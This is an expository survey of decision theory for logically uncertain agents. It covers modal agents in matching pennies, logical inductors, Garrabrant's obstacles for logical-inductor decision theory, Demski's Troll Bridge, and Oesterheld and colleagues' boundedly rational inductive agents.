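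The human can't simulate the agent but doesn't need to, because the human knows that the agent will predict the human's number and choose the best reply. The human therefore writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, since anything higher would leave it with nothing. If the agent couldn't simulate its opponent and was known to always write 5, the human's best choice would be 5. The agent ends up with 4 less because it can predict the human.

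In other games, such as matching pennies, the player who looks further ahead wins. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* studies this game when it is played by modal agents, which are programs like FairBot that act on what PA proves about their opponent. For any finite set of such agents on one side, some agent on the other side beats them all.

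At each world in the table, the winner makes the choice that would have beaten its opponent at the previous world. A modal agent's choice can change only finitely many times down the table, however its opponent plays, so it eventually settles, and from the next world on the winner makes the right reply. No modal agent can follow this rule forever, because the rule refers to infinitely many worlds. But a modal agent can follow it up to some world by which every opponent in the set has settled, and then keep its choice.

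Choosing a modal agent at random doesn't protect a player. Modal agents can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so for any way of choosing at random, some finite set contains the chosen agent with a probability of, say, 99%. The opponent can submit an agent that beats every agent in that set. The game therefore has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing their own. In the post, letting the agents themselves randomise restores an equilibrium, in which each chooses heads with probability one half.

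A commenter on the post thought such difficulties were a reason to work less on modal agents and more on logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them.

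## Estimating the outcomes instead of proving them

Suppose action 2 gives 5, and action 1 gives 10 unless the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7, in which case it gives 0. As before, modal UDT with a limit on proof length takes action 2, because that is the only action whose outcome it can prove. Most people would take action 1. They can't compute the digit either, but about one in ten digits of π is a 7, so action 1 is worth roughly 0.9 × 10 = 9. To choose as they do, an agent needs probabilities for statements it has neither proved nor refuted.

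### Why ordinary probability theory rules this out

In probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, arithmetic proves it, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and an agent that obeys the rule must be at least as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same is true of its negation. The theory therefore allows only the probabilities 0 and 1 for the claim, which is why Savage's bettor had to compute a remote digit of π before betting on it. The assumption that an agent knows every logical truth is called *logical omniscience*.

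Probability theory provides a way to reason about what a computer will output when someone hasn't seen its input, but not when they know both the input and the program and just haven't worked out the result.

A standard defence of the theory is that a person whose probabilities break its rules will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this asks too much, because a bookmaker can set up a Dutch book just by knowing one logical fact that the bettor doesn't. Ian Hacking had suggested in 1967 that an implication should constrain the agent only once the agent has proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this leaves open which probabilities to use before then. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a related criticism of Halpern and Pass, who describe unfinished computations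 with ordinary probabilities even though making probabilities obey the rules takes computation.

### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting argument but limit the bookmaker's computing power. They treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The market lists new prices every day, while a slow process publishes theorems. On day n, the process might publish everything PA proves in at most n characters.

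A trader is a program that buys and sells at the listed prices, and its computing time on day n can grow no faster than a fixed power of n. Its shares have a value under each assignment of true and false that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. The trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains have no limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

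For example, the price of "1 + 1 = 2" can't stay at 50 cents, because after the theorem appears, a trader could buy a share every day at a certain profit of 50 cents. The prices of sentences that no theorem will ever settle also constrain each other. PA proves neither ¬□⊥ nor □⊥, but it proves that exactly one of them is true. If their prices were 30 and 20 cents, a trader could buy one share of each for 50 cents, and the pair would be worth 1 dollar whichever was true. The two prices must therefore approach a total of 1 dollar.

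Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such prices. Each day it combines a growing number of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no money. These prices exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. Without this requirement, a trader could profit at every price from a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents, by buying below 50 cents and selling at any other price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

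### What the price of a digit tells the agent

Let the sentence for day n be "the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7". These sentences are easy to write down, but as far as anyone knows, the digits take far too long to compute by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if no efficient method, even one that uses past prices, can pick out a subsequence where the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 10 cents.

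The 10¹⁰⁰th digit comes up on day 100. At a price of 10 cents, the agent values action 1 at 9 and takes it, long before any proof appears. A proof would eventually move the price either to 0, raising the agent's estimate to 10, or to 1 dollar, lowering the estimate to 0.

However, the theorem only covers the limit, so it guarantees nothing about day 100. If every price on day 23 were set to zero, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it is one. A logical inductor may therefore price the digit at 90 cents on day 100. The agent would then value action 1 at 1 and take the 5.

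Nobody can calculate how long to wait for a good price, either. Suppose a program could compute, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1 dollar. One could then decide whether PA proves a given sentence by searching simultaneously for a proof and for a price that is too low after the computed day. If PA proves the sentence, the first search succeeds. If it doesn't, the price tends to something below 1 dollar, so the second search succeeds for some margin. But no program can decide what PA proves, so no program can compute these days. *ARCHES* lists the lack of useful estimates of computing time among the theory's main gaps.

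The consistency problem, in which action 1 gets the better outcome if PA is consistent, remains hard too. PA neither proves nor refutes ¬□⊥, so the price of that sentence tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1 dollar. If that value is below 50 cents, which the definition allows, an agent that multiplies payoffs by prices takes the wrong action.

Limited versions of the problem are easier. For any computable function f, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer characters" tends to 1 dollar as n grows. An agent with PA alone and a limit on its proofs had to settle for 5 when a reward of 10 depended on such a sentence. If it used these prices on a series of such problems, it would eventually take the 10 without any added axiom.

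An agent can also use prices in place of proofs about another player. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that an agent use the price of "the opponent cooperates" when it meets an unfamiliar program and hasn't yet proved what that program will do.

### Bets about an action that nobody takes

In these examples, the sentence in question had nothing to do with the agent's choice. A general decision rule has to estimate what each action would lead to. The obvious rule is to calculate the expected value of the outcome given that the agent takes each action, and take the action with the highest value. The probability of B given A is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of A.

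In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant shows that this rule can fail on the five-and-ten problem, even when the agent faces it every day. With some logical inductors, the agent keeps taking the five.

The failure comes from bets on the action the agent doesn't take. Suppose a share in "the agent takes the ten" costs 10 cents and a share in "the agent takes the ten and gets 10 dollars" costs 2 cents. The probability of getting 10 dollars given that the agent takes the ten is then 20%. A trader who wants to lower it can buy one share of the first sentence and sell five of the second, for a net cost of zero. If the agent takes the five, all six shares are worthless and the trader loses nothing. If the agent takes the ten, the trader receives 1 dollar and owes 5 dollars.

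A trader with most of the market's money can keep the ten looking worse than the five. The agent then takes the five, so the trader loses nothing on the bet and can repeat it the next day. The agent learns nothing by conditioning on an action it never takes, because no result comes in to correct the price.

A commenter on the post replied that giving probability 1 to whatever the agent has already proved solves the five-and-ten problem. That works here, but estimates were meant to handle problems where the agent has no such proof. Another commenter asked whether a single rich trader was a realistic worry. The answer was that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to study the worst case.

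### What random exploration repairs

Garrabrant considers making the agent take each action at random with a small probability ε. The trader then loses money whenever the agent happens to take the ten, and the agent learns to take it except when it acts at random. But some actions are disastrous even if taken rarely.

Less obviously, a random action may have different consequences from a deliberate one. To illustrate, suppose the agent gets the bill it takes, plus $100 times the market's probability that it takes the $5 bill. The market has the same information as the agent but can't predict when the agent will explore. Let ε be 1% for each bill.

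| Usual choice | Payoff for the five | Payoff for the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 104 | 109 |
| Ten | 6 | 11 |

In both rows the ten pays 5 dollars more, so the agent learns to take it and usually gets 11 dollars. If it had kept taking the five, it would usually have got 104. By exploring, the agent learns what happens when it departs from its habit once, but the bonus depends on the habit. For the same reason, Garrabrant expects an agent of this kind to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it.

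### A bit that the agent already knows

The second obstacle remains even if the predictor is powerful enough to foresee exploration. The agent knows the value of a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the predictor doesn't. When b is 1, the agent gets a large bonus if the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the five had b been 0.

Let the bonus be 100 dollars. An agent that takes the five when b is 0 and the ten when b is 1 gets 5 or 110, an average of 57.5. But an agent that uses what it knows always gets 10. When b is 0, it can't get the bonus, so it takes the ten. When b is 1, its present choice doesn't affect the prediction about the other case, so it takes the ten again.

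If the agent didn't know b either, it would learn to take the five, because the predictor would reward exploring into it. (The post has "10" here, which looks like a slip.) An updateless agent with ordinary probabilities could ignore what it knows about b and use its earlier beliefs to choose a plan for both cases. Garrabrant says nobody knows how to do this with a logical inductor, because its beliefs don't come from a fixed starting point the agent can go back to.

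Before learning b, the agent would want to commit to the better plan or rewrite itself to follow it. A satisfactory decision theory shouldn't give its agents a reason to abandon it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem had long obstructed proofs that agents do so when they must prove their actions good. The paper sketches basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, under several versions of updateless decision theory.

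### Troll Bridge

An agent that uses probabilities is still subject to Löb's theorem if it also believes what it proves. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay off it for 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.

In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge under a crossing agent if and only if PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. This problem is nearly the same as the earlier one, where action 2 gave 5 and action 1 gave 10 if PA was consistent. Modal UDT fails in the same way, by finding a proof that crossing leads to −10. Demski finds the proof strange but doesn't fault the decision, since the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe.

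An agent that weighs risks should do better. If it thinks there is a 99% chance that the bridge will hold, crossing has an expected payoff of 9.8. Demski's second agent first applies a form of the chicken rule, taking any action to which it assigns probability 0. Otherwise, it compares expected payoffs and stays if they are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Let X be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

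1. Suppose PA proves X, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent respects proofs, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It can't have crossed for the payoff, so it must have given crossing probability 0.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if PA proves X, X is true. This argument works within PA, and by Löb's theorem PA proves X.
5. The agent is now certain that crossing leads to −10, so it stays.

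The agent would stay even if the explosion cost only a millionth of a dollar, because it sees no chance of crossing safely.

Exploration doesn't help if the troll counts a random crossing as a dumb reason, because step 2 then leaves two possible explanations and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. Demski also claims, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor could cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then discover the argument and stop crossing.

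One commenter thought the reasoning sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would thereby have proved its own system consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. This is a fair defence of the first agent, but the second can cross without such a proof. Demski replied that one shouldn't evaluate an action by assuming that only a mad agent would take it. A chess player who did this might avoid a move because it looked insane, even though it looked insane only because the player avoided it.

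Another objection is that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does in a tie. If the agent crosses in a tie, Demski has the troll blow up the bridge after ties as well, and the proof still works. The troll then has to be designed for the particular agent, much as an evil problem is. An agent that learns from rewards without using logic can cross the bridge if it starts out optimistic enough.

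Dropping the chicken rule would allow spurious proofs again. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski instead lets what an agent expects from an action differ from what it has proved about that action. The agent may then cross even though it has proved that crossing is bad, so step 2 fails. This makes crossing permissible, but it doesn't explain why staying would be a mistake.

### Judging an agent by its record

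Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that faces an endless sequence of decision problems. In each round it chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't choose, which avoids the question of what they would have led to.

The agent considers a class of hypotheses, such as all programs within some limit on running time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions:

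- **No overestimation.** In the limit, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** The agent *rejects* a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If it does so infinitely often, it must also have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendation. Adding up the reward minus the promise over all tests gives the hypothesis's record, which must fall without limit over the rounds of rejection.

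Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem in every round, with rewards of 0.5 and 1. One hypothesis always recommends the ten and promises 1. It is right in every test, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent must therefore estimate 1. Because it is not allowed to overestimate, its average reward tends to 1, so it takes the ten in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Unlike in the market, a false belief about the ten can't last, because the agent has to test the hypothesis before it can go on rejecting it.

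The same reasoning applies to the consistency problem if the agent faces it repeatedly and sees the reward each time. The hypothesis "take action 1 and get the better outcome" always turns out to be correct, so the agent comes to follow it, even though PA never proves what action 1 leads to.

Oesterheld and colleagues let an agent choose in round t between a fixed reward and a reward equal to the 2ᵗth binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. If the fixed reward is 0.6, a hypothesis that promises 0.6 for taking it is always right. Suppose instead that the fixed reward is 0.4 and a hypothesis promises 0.49 for choosing the digit. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis yield 0.5 on average, so it can't keep rejecting the hypothesis. The agent therefore learns to take the fixed reward in the first case and the digit in the second.

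The criterion also gives an answer in a problem that resembles an evil one. The first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. No agent can both know what each option is worth and choose the better one, because whichever it chooses, the other is worth more. Under the criterion, the agent learns to take the first option, since the second gives 0 whenever the agent takes it.

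An auction among hypotheses can implement such an agent. The hypotheses bid for control of each round, and none can bid more than it owns. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Small allowances let every hypothesis bid again, but the total allowance per round shrinks toward zero. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, though Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it always needs more.

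The guarantees hold only in the limit and only relative to the chosen class of hypotheses. The theory does not help an agent decide a single bet about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, and an agent that meets the criterion may bet badly for any finite number of rounds. Such an agent also aims only at the current reward and ignores how a choice affects later problems.

Oesterheld and colleagues considered using logical inductors to calculate expected payoffs, but rejected the idea because of Garrabrant's first obstacle. Randomising would avoid this obstacle, but they don't think rationality should require an agent to act at random. They conjecture that logical inductors with randomisation could still be used to build agents that meet their criterion.

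The criterion allows very different outcomes when two such agents play each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they can settle into cooperating almost all the time or defecting almost all the time.
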